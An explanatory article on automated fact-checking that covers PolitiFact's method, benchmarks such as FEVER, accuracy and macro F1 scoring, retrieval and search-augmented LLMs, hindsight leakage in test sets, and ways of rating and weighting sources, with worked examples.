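# Automated fact-checking: accuracy, source credibility, confident errors and effects on belief

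## What automated fact-checking is and how it is scored

Automated fact-checking is the use of software to find evidence on a claim and judge whether it is true. The claim might be a sentence from a speech or a post on social media, and the evidence can include articles, statistics and official documents. The verdict can be true, false, mixed or unverifiable, or a grade on a longer scale. Most current systems rely on a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok, the assistant on the social network X, run on LLMs.

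Automated fact-checking imitates a branch of journalism. Publishers have long checked their own articles before printing them, while organisations such as PolitiFact, an American website launched in 2007, check what other people have said in public. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) describes the website's process. Staff search speeches, advertisements, interviews and posts for statements that rest on a verifiable fact, matter to the public and are likely to spread. A writer researches one of these statements, interviews people on the record and drafts an article with a recommended rating. A panel of at least three editors then decides the rating, and PolitiFact publishes the article with a list of its sources.

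Fact-checking takes about a day for a typical article, according to *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* (Hassan, Arslan and colleagues, 2017). The paper also cites an earlier finding that a phrase usually travels from the news media to blogs in two and a half hours. Volume is also a problem. The transcripts of the 21 American primary debates of 2015 and 2016 contained 30,737 sentences, from which CNN published 224 verdicts and PolitiFact 118. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) collected PolitiFact's whole archive up to October 2024, which held 25,224 claims, or roughly four a day since the site began. By contrast, X users sent chatbots more than 1.5 million English-language requests for a fact-check in eight months of 2025.

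Professional checkers have also lost one of their main ways of reaching readers. For eight years Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with independent American journalists who chose claims circulating on its platforms and checked them with original reporting. When they found a post false or misleading, Meta showed it to fewer people, according to PolitiFact. *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact* (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025) reported on 7 January 2025 that the company was ending the arrangement. Meta planned to replace it with notes written by users, as on X, according to *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes* (Associated Press, 2025). The decision left more of the checking on Facebook to users and whatever tools they have.

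### One claim, step by step

On 18 December 2024, with Congress two days from a government shutdown, the Democratic congresswoman Sara Jacobs wrote on X that the shutdowns of 2013 and 2018 "cost our economy billions of dollars each". PolitiFact rated the claim True the next day. *Fact-check* (Sherman and Jacobson, 2024) sets out the evidence and shows what an automated fact-checker has to reproduce.

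Fact-checking begins with selecting a claim. PolitiFact rated only Jacobs's assertion about cost, though the post also mocked an advisory committee for its talk of efficiency and blamed House Republicans for the earlier shutdowns. PolitiFact also had to reword the sentence, because Jacobs's phrase "the 2013 and 2018 ones" is unclear without the line before it. Software that reads one sentence at a time can fail at this step, before it searches for evidence.

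The next step is finding evidence. The non-partisan Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the five-week shutdown of 2018–19 cut output by $11 billion over the following two quarters, and that $3 billion of this was never regained. Moody's Analytics, a private forecaster, put the cost of the 16-day shutdown of 2013 at $20 billion. The White House budget office had counted 120,000 fewer private-sector jobs in the first half of October 2013. Sherman and Jacobson list more than 20 sources, including five email interviews. No search engine could have returned those interviews, because they did not exist until the reporters conducted them.

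How the reporters weighed their sources is harder to see on the page. Jacobs's own office supplied the Congressional Budget Office figure, and the White House of 2013 was a party to the dispute that shut down the government. The reporters also consulted Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of a centre-right think tank, who put the usual loss in the single-digit billions and added that this is modest in an economy of more than $27 trillion. His agreement on the amount carries weight because he had no obvious reason to help a Democrat. A system that only counted supporting documents would not take such motives into account.

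The next step is to reach a verdict. The estimates differ by a factor of several, partly because some measure output lost temporarily, which is a larger sum than output lost permanently. All of them, even the $3 billion estimate, support the word "billions". The same evidence would have counted against Jacobs if she had written that the 2018 shutdown permanently destroyed $11 billion. Timing can also affect the verdict. In October 2013, just after that year's shutdown began, PolitiFact rated a similar claim by another Democrat only Mostly True, noting that the damage could be modest if the shutdown was short and workers received back pay.

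The last step in automated fact-checking is to explain the verdict. A human fact-check is mainly explanation and ends with a rating. In *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) say that a system's explanation should be readable, convincing and faithful to how the system reached its verdict. An explanation may meet some of these criteria without meeting the others. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes one entry in a 2026 research contest on writing full fact-checking articles. The organisers gave each system a claim, its verdict and a set of source documents, so a system could do well without judging the claim itself. They scored each article on its agreement with the professional article, the accuracy and completeness of its citations, and its coverage of the evidence.

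Guo and colleagues group these steps into three stages: claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification, which covers both the verdict and its explanation. There is no separate stage for weighing sources. Most of the systems they surveyed treated a source such as Wikipedia or the top results of a search engine as reliable, so "true" meant only "consistent with that source".

### From ClaimBuster to chatbots

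The idea of splitting fact-checking into parts that software could attempt one by one dates from 2014. ClaimBuster, built by Hassan and colleagues at the University of Texas at Arlington, concentrated on the first part, finding sentences worth checking. Paid volunteers, most of them students, professors and journalists, labelled sentences from presidential debates as containing no factual claim, an unimportant one or one worth checking. A statistical classifier learned from these labels to score any new sentence between 0 and 1. The most informative features were past-tense verbs and numbers, and the Jacobs sentence contains both. Of the sentences worth checking, 45% contained a number, compared with 6% of those with no factual claim. In the primary debates, the sentences that CNN chose to check averaged 0.433, and the rest averaged 0.258.

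ClaimBuster also compared new claims with a store of published fact-checks, which takes little computation and works because politicians repeat themselves. The cost of federal shutdowns, for example, comes up repeatedly, and Jacobson (2025) covered it again in *How much could the federal shutdown cost?*, published in October 2025, a month into another shutdown. An old verdict does not automatically apply to a new claim, though, because PolitiFact rates a statement on what was known when the speaker made it. For claims with no match, ClaimBuster could query databases and the web, and it returned a verdict for some kinds of claim. Even so, its builders wrote in 2017 that no existing system automated fact-checking from end to end.

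To make progress on the later steps, researchers needed far more than the few hundred example claims they had. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) supplied 185,445. Annotators rewrote sentences from Wikipedia as short claims and altered many by negating them, swapping a name or making them vaguer. Other annotators, who did not know the original sentence, labelled each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo and marked the sentences that supported or refuted it. The first system built for the task chose the right label 50.91% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. When Thorne and colleagues also required the right evidence for claims labelled Supported or Refuted, the figure fell to 31.87%.

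FEVER made the problem tractable by using short, artificial claims and treating Wikipedia as correct. Over the next few years models improved greatly on such tests, and then LLMs made it possible for one program to handle the whole sequence. A user pastes in a claim, and the chatbot searches, reads, decides and explains in a single reply. This is convenient, but when the verdict is wrong, the reader cannot easily tell whether the search, the choice of sources or the reasoning failed.

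People now use automated fact-checking in three forms. In the first and most visible, members of the public ask a chatbot directly. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, describe how people on X reply to a post with some version of "@grok is this true?" and Grok usually answers beneath it within seconds. Nobody reviews the answer before it appears. The second form is tools used inside newsrooms, fact-checking organisations and platforms. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) describes these as LLMs set within a chain of separate stages, whose output goes to a journalist or moderator who decides what to do with it. DeVerna and colleagues note that the fact-checking site Snopes is among the organisations testing LLMs on political claims. The third form is bots that draft notes for social media posts, chiefly for Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, where human raters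 decide whether a note appears. Errors therefore reach readers differently in each form, and a test of one form does not show how well the others work.

### Verdict scales

The simplest scale has two labels, true and false. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" for systems that never examine whether their evidence is sound, because such a system can report only what its sources say. PolitiFact uses six grades, which Adair defines as follows:

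- True: accurate, with nothing significant missing.
- Mostly True: accurate, but in need of clarification or more information.
- Half True: right in part, but missing important details or stripped of its context.
- Mostly False: has some truth in it, but passes over critical facts that would change the picture.
- False: not accurate.
- Pants on Fire: not accurate, and ridiculous.

The middle grades depend as much on the impression a statement leaves as on its literal truth. In 2016, for example, CNN's labels included "True but Misleading" and "It's Complicated." The number of labels also varies by publisher, from 2 to 27 in one research collection of published fact-checks covered in the survey by Guo and colleagues.

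"Mixed" and "not enough evidence" are easy to confuse. A mixed verdict means that good evidence shows the claim is partly right, while "not enough evidence" means that the evidence doesn't show whether the claim is true or false. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to choose NotEnoughInfo for "Shakira is Canadian" if the evidence only called her a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. PolitiFact has no grade for insufficient evidence. It puts the burden of proof on the speaker, and a claim that nobody can substantiate must either go unrated or receive one of the six grades. When DeVerna and colleagues tested LLMs on PolitiFact's claims, they added a "Not Enough Information" label to give the models an alternative to guessing, but they had no human verdicts of that kind for comparison.

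A system's measured accuracy depends heavily on the number of labels. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, reached nearly 70% accuracy when sorting PolitiFact claims into true and false. On PolitiFact's full rating scale, the same study found accuracy between 10% and 47%, depending on the grade.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and macro F1

Researchers usually score a system by running it on claims that professional fact-checkers have already rated and counting how often its verdicts match theirs. The professional's rating is called the reference verdict. The table gives invented results for 100 claims, of which human fact-checkers rated 70 false, 20 mixed and 10 true.

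| Reference verdict | System: false | System: mixed | System: true | Total | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 65 | 3 | 2 | 70 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Mixed | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| True | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Total | 82 | 10 | 8 | 100 | | | |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the reference, here 65 + 6 + 4 out of 100, or 75%. Precision and recall are calculated separately for each label. The system labeled eight claims true and the fact-checkers agreed on four, so its precision for "true" is 4/8, or 0.50. The fact-checkers rated ten claims true and the system found four of them, so its recall is 4/10, or 0.40. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either is low. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all labels, here 0.57.

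The gap between 75% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.57 comes from the rare labels. A program that answered "false" to everything would have an accuracy of 70% on these claims, nearly as good as the system in the table, but a macro F1 of 0.27. Real archives are similarly lopsided. Wack and Warren cite a count in which True and Mostly True made up 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts and 29% of those at Snopes, which is unsurprising when checkers look for statements that seem doubtful. The public's questions have a different mix. Users asked Grok about posts in January and February 2026, and of the 19,042 it judged true or false, it called 51.4% true. Accuracy measured on a fact-checker's archive may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on the questions people ask a chatbot.

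Precision and recall can also reveal a bias toward one verdict that overall accuracy hides. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, judge claims from memory. Its accuracy was 64%, but it recognised 83% of the refuted claims and only 35% of the supported ones, so a user asking about a true claim would probably have received the wrong answer.

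None of these scores reflects how far off a verdict is. On PolitiFact's scale, calling a True claim Mostly True counts as one error, the same as calling it Pants on Fire. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucination to Truth* that such measures also score an answer only as right or wrong, without assessing the quality of its reasoning.

The reference verdict is a human judgement. PolitiFact's editor Angie Drobnic Holan told the American Press Institute that the three editors vote, and that they sometimes disagree over whether a claim is Half True or Mostly True, or False or Mostly False. People disagree even on simpler tasks. Two people working for Wack and Warren sorted 100 of Grok's replies into true, false, mixed and declined, and they agreed on 84%. Where both had chosen either true or false, they agreed on 99%, so nearly all their disagreements were about what counted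 as "mixed". A six-grade scale has several boundaries like this, so a system can lose marks on claims that the editors themselves disagreed about.

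## Finding the evidence

An automated fact-checker can get evidence from three places: the model's memory of its training data, the open web, and a curated database of vetted documents, such as published fact-checks. Memory is quick to use, but it includes nothing from after training ended and gives readers no source to check. The web is current, but it mixes good pages with outdated, irrelevant and false ones. A curated database leaves out much of that bad material, but it contains only what its builders have added. In the largest comparison so far, where the evidence came from affected accuracy far more than the choice of model did.

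### From claim to prompt

Searching for evidence, or retrieval, starts with a query, and the simplest query is the claim itself. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, sent each claim to Google word for word. DeVerna and colleagues put the speaker's name before the claim, so the shutdown claim from the previous section would become "Sara Jacobs claimed" followed by her words. A claim with several parts can make a poor query, because there may be no single page that covers all of it. Some systems therefore break the claim into questions first, such as what the 2013 shutdown cost and what the 2018 one cost.

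Recent chatbots write their own queries and can search more than once. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model searches, reads the results and searches again until it judges the evidence sufficient or reaches a set limit. The loop is often short. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model from 2026, searched 1.58 times per prompt on average and received about 23 results each time.

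The search system then has to rank what it finds. An older method, which *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) uses as a baseline, compares words. It gives each word in a document a weight that rises with the word's frequency there and falls with the number of other documents that contain it, so "shutdown" counts for much more than "the". The claim and each document become lists of weights, or vectors, and the system scores each pair by cosine similarity:

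cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the query vector, d is the document vector, and the score runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for weights in identical proportions. If a claim has weights of 2 for "shutdown", 1 for "cost" and 1 for "billions", a page with weights of 2, 1 and 0 for the same words scores 0.91. A page about hospital budgets with weights of 0, 1 and 1 scores 0.58.

Word matching misses a page that describes the same event as a "lapse in federal funding". Newer systems therefore use a neural network to turn each sentence into a vector, called an embedding, that is close to the vectors of sentences with similar meanings. DeVerna's team computed embeddings for 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and retrieved the three, six or nine closest to each claim. Both methods measure only resemblance, so a page that repeats a false claim can rank as high as one that refutes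 it in nearly the same words.

Finally, the program pastes the best results into the model's prompt along with the claim and instructions for judging it. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model may receive much less than a full page. Yao and colleagues supplied up to five search results, each with its title, link and snippet (the few lines that a search engine shows under a link). Chatbots usually receive snippets first and can then open the pages, but Luna opened none in 53.6% of its searches.

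### Fifteen models on PolitiFact's claims

DeVerna and colleagues compared all three ways of supplying evidence on the same task in a July 2026 paper in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, most of them from late 2024 and early 2025. Each model received a claim and the speaker's name, then chose one of PolitiFact's six grades or "Not Enough Information". The scores here cover 6,137 claims from every year between 2007 and 2024.

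The team used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to condense each PolitiFact article into a paragraph for the database. Two people compared 100 of these summaries with the originals. One found all of them faithful, and the other found minor inaccuracies in three. The table shows macro F1 for selected models, with six summaries in the prompt when the database was used.

| Model | Memory | Web search | Database | Search and database |
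|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
| o1 | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

Most models scored between 0.1 and 0.3 when they answered from memory. Reasoning modes, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering, raised scores by only 0.06 on average and lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 0.03. This is unsurprising, since more reasoning cannot supply a figure that the model never learned.

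Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by about 0.35, but both Gemini models did slightly worse with it. DeVerna and colleagues attribute the difference to Gemini's failure to find useful pages. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a web address in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, whereas GPT-4o gave at least one in 64% of its answers. GPT-4o linked mostly to fact-checking sites, news outlets and government pages, and its sources leaned left. Gemini's lack of links suggests that it found few useful pages but doesn't prove it, because an answer without a link may still have drawn on a search.

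The database raised most of the larger models' scores to nearly 0.9, and the number of summaries they received (three, six or nine) made little difference. Combining the database with search helped GPT-4o slightly, but GPT-4o mini did worse than with the database alone.

### Looking up an existing verdict

DeVerna and colleagues conclude from these results that LLMs are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their ability to reason about it. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary from Stanford, where DeVerna works, calls a curated database the most promising current approach.

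The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion, because the database contained the answers. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and nearly every claim in the test had its own summary. The matching summary was among the top three results for 96% of claims and among the top six for 98%, so a model only had to recognise the claim and copy the verdict. The matching summary came first for at least half the claims, so a program that copied the top result's verdict without using an LLM would have agreed with PolitiFact at least half the time, compared with 27% for GPT-4o working from memory.

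The same objection applies, less strongly, to the gains from web search. PolitiFact's articles were online throughout the test. With search, 46% of GPT-4o's answers and 44% of GPT-4o mini's linked to the article about the claim being checked. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) cites a 2022 study of earlier test collections with the same problem, in which the evidence often came from the fact-checking article that announced the verdict.

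Having the right information was not always enough. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, scored only 0.38 with six summaries, even though its prompt nearly always contained the correct grade. GPT-4o with both search and the database recognised only 64% of the Pants on Fire claims, a grade for which the database search also worked less well. When the matching summary was missing, models usually picked a grade instead of choosing "Not Enough Information".

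The experiment does show that LLMs are good at matching a claim to an earlier fact-check and reporting its verdict. This is useful, though ClaimBuster was already attempting it in 2017. The database results provide very little evidence about whether the models can check a claim that nobody has checked before.

### More verdicts, more of them wrong

Yao and colleagues tested claims that were unlikely to have been fact-checked already. They had GPT-4o write news stories containing deliberate errors, such as the wrong date for a tennis final. They then split the stories by hand into 697 claims. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o judged each claim twice, first without search results and then with Google results in the prompt.

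With search, GPT-4o left 16% of claims unassessed, down from 45% without it. Correct assessments rose from 49% to 69% of claims, but wrong ones also rose, from 4.7% to 13%. The model's definite assessments were therefore less reliable with search, when 92 of 585 (16%) were wrong, than from memory, when 33 of 382 (9%) were wrong.

Search also made GPT-4o less accurate on true claims, which is hard to see in the averages. The share of false claims it assessed correctly rose from 38% to 70% with search, but the share of true claims it assessed correctly fell from 87% to 67%. Because about three-quarters of the claims were false, this decline barely affects overall accuracy. It would matter a great deal on X, where Grok judged about half of users' posts to be true.

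Irrelevant search results accounted for 55 of the 92 errors, and faulty reasoning about the results for another 27. In the remaining ten cases, Google had returned nothing. Overall, it returned nothing for 114 claims, and GPT-4o still gave an assessment for 74 of them. Yao and colleagues suspect this was due to the wording of the prompt, which introduced "the related search snippets" and then showed an empty list. The model may have treated the absence of results as evidence that the claim was false. Because most claims in the collection were false, such a guess would usually be right even though the model had no evidence for it.

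### Search in the models of 2026

Tests show that this pattern only partly holds for newer models. Walters and colleagues assembled 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as a footballer's club or a drug's safety label. They then presented either the current or the outdated version of each fact and asked whether it was accurate. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna, using OpenAI's own web search, were as follows:

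| GPT-5.6 Luna | Definite verdicts | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 345 | 192 | 153 | 55.7% |
| With search | 443 | 432 | 11 | 97.5% |

With search, Luna gave more definite verdicts and far fewer wrong ones, the opposite of what happened with GPT-4o. The team also gave Luna and five open models a fixed set of search results. All six models made fewer errors with search than without it, although Google's gemma-4-31b still got 80 of 351 verdicts wrong.

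Better models are probably only part of the explanation. The facts in this test all had a clear answer in an official filing, a drug label, Wikipedia or a similar source, whereas GPT-4o had to judge details of invented events that no page would mention. The test was also designed to make answering from memory harder, since the models had learned the outdated facts.

Luna still makes some errors when the answer is easy to find. In August 2026 Walters and colleagues asked it whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, but Luna answered yes and cited PayPal's own website. It had searched once and opened none of the 18 results.

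In many of these failures, the model relied on snippets. With the fixed search results, answers from snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Among the open models, the figures for sports were 20.2% and 2.1%. Sports snippets are especially misleading because about 70% of the sets of ten snippets mentioned the old club, and about the same share mentioned the new one.

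A model might skip the page more often on questions that are harder for other reasons, so this comparison alone does not prove that snippets cause errors. Walters and colleagues also ran an experiment with 50 outdated claims about athletes. When gemma-4-31b had to find the right page among the search results, it endorsed 14 of the 50 claims, all without opening a page. When the researchers put the page directly into the prompt, it endorsed none. The smaller qwen3-8b sometimes repeated an athlete's old club even with the correct page in its prompt. Its wrong endorsements fell only from 16 out of 49 to 8.

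On harder questions, frontier models also gain from search but still fail often. Hu and colleagues selected 144 questions about fast-changing facts, many of which require several pieces of evidence. Search raised accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1% for GPT-5.4, from 34.0% to 64.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 26.4% to 49.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. All 13 models improved, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most, so the older Gemini models' problem with search seems to have been resolved. The accuracy figures understate performance on everyday questions, because the creators of the hardest set kept rewriting its questions until leading models failed.

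Hu's team then traced the errors of the two leading models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They first checked whether the search had returned the necessary information. Next they reran the model with only the correct evidence, to see whether the model could interpret it. If it succeeded, they added the other search results back in. If it then failed, the extra pages had misled it. This was the main source of error, ahead of failures to find the evidence.

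That finding conflicts with DeVerna's claim that access to information is the key limitation, but the two tests posed different problems. DeVerna's database supplied a summary with a verdict attached, so the models usually had nothing to reconcile, whereas Hu's models had to decide which of several conflicting pages applied. Access still mattered, since GPT-5.4 performed substantially worse with outside search tools than with OpenAI's own. Neither 2026 test used fact-checkers' claims or a graded scale of verdicts, so although they show that search has improved, they don't show how the newer models would score on PolitiFact's six grades.

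### How much evidence, and in what order

Retrieving more pages does not always help, because irrelevant ones can mislead a model. Bernardelle and colleagues measured the effect of length by itself. They took claims with known evidence and placed that evidence at 11 different positions in unrelated text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. The full prompts ranged from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes).

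Five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters generally became less accurate as the prompt grew. They were also more accurate when the evidence was at the beginning or end of the prompt than in the middle. On one set of Wikipedia-based claims, Llama-3.1-70B scored at least 83% at every prompt length when the evidence came first. When the evidence was 70% of the way through, its accuracy ranged from 83% in the shortest prompt to 64% in one of about 8,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B's accuracy varied much less, so sensitivity to position depends on the model as well as prompt length.

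Placing the strongest evidence first can help a system, but the advantage may be shrinking. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the correct pages together with outdated ones and found that neither the position of the correct pages nor the number of outdated ones had a significant effect.

The kind of distracting page mattered more. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of questions correctly with only the right evidence, and 64.6% when outdated pages accompanied it. Accuracy fell to 55.6% when the mixture included pages on a slightly different question, many of them newer than the correct page. For example, the answer to who has won the most Grammys for Album of the Year depends on whether sound engineers count or only performing artists. A model that simply relies on the newest page will get such questions wrong. Random filler is easier to ignore, so experiments that use it probably underestimate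 the harm from real search results.

### Why new claims are hardest

All three sources of evidence are weakest when a claim is new. The model's training ended before the event, and a fact-check database has no entry on the claim until somebody writes one. The web may contain little except many accounts repeating the claim and older pages describing the situation before the event. Ranking pages by their similarity to the claim then favours the repetitions. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this "breaking news problem", since most of their claims were years old.

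Claims that are merely obscure pose a similar problem because they get little coverage. Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge its own news stories from memory. It failed to give a correct, properly reasoned assessment for 39% of claims from national and international stories and 80% of claims from local ones. Most of these failures were refusals to assess the claim rather than wrong answers.

Tests on old claims tend to hide the problem, because the web now contains evidence that did not exist when the claims first circulated. Lu and Setiawan give the example of the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. Facebook treated it as false in April 2020 and removed posts that repeated it, then allowed them again in May 2021 as the hypothesis began to attract serious attention. A model that judges the claim today can read about the later debate, which was not available to a checker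 in April 2020.

To measure this advantage, Lu and Setiawan used AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with evidence from the web. They removed pages from fact-checking sites and tried to establish when each remaining page first appeared. The system told true claims from false ones with 78.2% accuracy when it had only evidence from before the claim, and 84.4% when later evidence was included. They attribute about half of the difference to hindsight and the rest to having less evidence when later pages were excluded. Answering "false" every time would score roughly 68% on claims like these, so later evidence accounts for a considerable part of the system's improvement over that baseline.

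For 54% of the claims in this comparison, Lu and Setiawan found no evidence that they could date to before the claim. About 60% of the pages had no reliable publication date, so some earlier evidence surely existed that they could not date. The 54% is therefore an upper limit on how often a checker would have started with no evidence.

Researchers can try to recreate the original conditions when they collect evidence. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) describes a collection, QuanTemp++, whose builders excluded more than 150 fact-checking sites and told the search engine to return only pages from before each claim. Lu and Setiawan found that 4.1% of the evidence was still from after the claim, though this was too little to affect accuracy noticeably.

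Even when the search results are filtered, the model may have memorised the outcome of the story or the published fact-check. Lu and Setiawan tested Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, for such knowledge by replacing the names in claims with placeholders. Without any evidence, the model identified 42% of true claims as true in their original form and 13% with the names hidden. This suggests that it was recalling particular events, although hiding the names also removes information that anyone would need to judge the claim.

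The surest remedy is to test models on claims made after their training ended. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) built *VeriTaS*, a collection of 25,000 claims checked by 104 fact-checking organisations, and add new claims every quarter. They found that models performed worse on claims published after their training data ended than on earlier ones, so a high score on an older collection probably overstates how well a system will handle new claims.

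## Rating sources and weighting what they say

Searches often return pages that contradict each other. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that the footballer Paul Pogba quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. Google returned a BBC article and one from the Iranian outlet Mehr News Agency that took opposite sides. To choose between them, a checker needs an estimate of how reliable each source is and a rule for combining their reports.

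### Ways of rating a publisher

The best-known ratings come from people. The company NewsGuard employs journalists to score news sites from 0 to 100. Its criteria include editorial standards, correction policies and transparency (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025, *Decoding AI Judgment*). Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rates publishers as high, medium or low credibility based on their factual accuracy, political bias, traffic and longevity. Both services rate whole publishers, and neither rating is a probability. A NewsGuard score of 70 doesn't mean that 70% of a site's claims are true, because an accurate site can still lose points for poor transparency.

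Expert ratings take time and money, so many sites have none. People also dispute the ratings that exist. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how AI models judge news brands, cautions that MBFC's ratings are contested and centred on the English-speaking world.

Truth-discovery algorithms estimate each source's reliability without experts, based on how often it agrees with the others. Suppose that five sites report on the same ten claims, and the algorithm begins with a majority vote on each claim. Sites A and B are in the majority on nine claims, while C, D and E are in the majority on six each. On the remaining claim, C, D and E outvote A and B three to two. Since A and B have better records, the algorithm gives them more weight and reverses the result on that claim. It then recalculates every site's record and repeats the process until the verdicts stop changing.

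This method can rate sources as accurate just because they agree. If C, D and E all copied the same false stories, they would form the majority on every claim and earn perfect records, and A and B would look unreliable. Some methods therefore also estimate which sources depend on each other and adjust their votes, according to the review of earlier work in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026).

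LLMs can also rate publishers. Loru's team had three models from 2024 classify 2,302 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable based on their homepage text. The models flagged between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini misclassified 33% of them.

All three models made this mistake much more often with right-leaning sites than with centrist or left-leaning ones. When asked which homepage words had affected their ratings, they frequently listed "Trump", "Biden" and "deep state" for unreliable sites, while two of them often listed "local news" for reliable ones. A homepage full of national politics may therefore lower a site's rating even if its reporting is good. The models also had no good way to judge a site's correction policy, which rarely appears on a homepage.

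Ratings agree most on sites with high or low credibility. MBFC had rated 977 of the same sites, and the models matched more than 90% of its high and low ratings. They differed on the medium ones, of which GPT-4o mini classified 75% as unreliable, Llama 3.1 66% and Gemini 1.5 Flash about half. Part of this disagreement arose because the question allowed only two answers, reliable or unreliable. Because the models' ratings were close to both NewsGuard's and MBFC's on the clear cases, the two services probably agree there too, but this evidence is indirect.

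People without training in journalism agree with the experts much less. Annotators in a study by Ge and colleagues used a five-point scale and rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as neutral or better, but MBFC considered about 30% of those sources unreliable. Ge's team suspects that the annotators trusted outlets for being popular.

### The odds formula

Probability theory supplies a simple rule for combining reports. Let r be the probability that a source is right about a claim. If the claim is true, the source affirms it with probability r. If the claim is false, the source affirms it with probability 1 − r. An affirmation therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the ratio of these two probabilities:

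new odds = old odds × r / (1 − r)

A denial multiplies the odds by the inverse, (1 − r) / r. A source with r = 0.5 leaves the odds unchanged, because its reports are no better than coin flips.

Suppose that a claim starts at even odds (1 to 1). Three websites with r = 0.7 affirm it, and a news agency with r = 0.9 denies it. Each website multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and the agency divides them by 0.9/0.1, or 9:

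1 × 2.33 × 2.33 × 2.33 ÷ 9 = 1.41

Odds of 1.41 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.41/2.41, or about 59%, so the claim is probably true. But this calculation assumes that the websites make their errors independently. If all three copied one report, only that report counts:

1 × 2.33 ÷ 9 = 0.26

The probability is now about 21%, and the claim is probably false. Counting copies as independent reports therefore reverses the verdict.

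Many real cases fall in between. Three reporters may write separate stories but rely on the same official. Shao and colleagues model this with a hidden source that several reports pass on imperfectly. The correlation between the reports' errors ranges from 0, when they are independent, to 1, when they are verbatim copies. For reports with r = 0.65, three that agree count as 1.70 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3, and as 1.27 at 0.6. Applied to the three websites above, the model gives the claim about a 31% probability of being true when the correlation is 0.3. Even a correlation of 0.05 brings the probability slightly below 50%.

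The result is also sensitive to r. If the agency is right 95% of the time instead of 90%, the probability that the claim is true falls from 59% to 40%, even with three independent websites. None of the rating methods above is precise enough to distinguish between those two levels of accuracy.

The formula also explains why the truth-discovery algorithm chose the minority's answer. If A and B are each right 90% of the time, together they multiply the odds by 9 × 9, or 81. Three sites that are each right 60% of the time multiply the odds by only 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4.

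The rule needs a small change for claims with many possible answers, such as the number of people killed in an earthquake. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give a version that accounts for how likely a source is to make a particular error. If a source's errors are spread evenly over n wrong answers, its report multiplies the odds of the answer it gives against any one alternative by n × r / (1 − r). Two independent sources that give the same exact figure are therefore stronger evidence than two that both answer yes to a yes-or-no question, because they would rarely arrive at the same wrong figure by chance.

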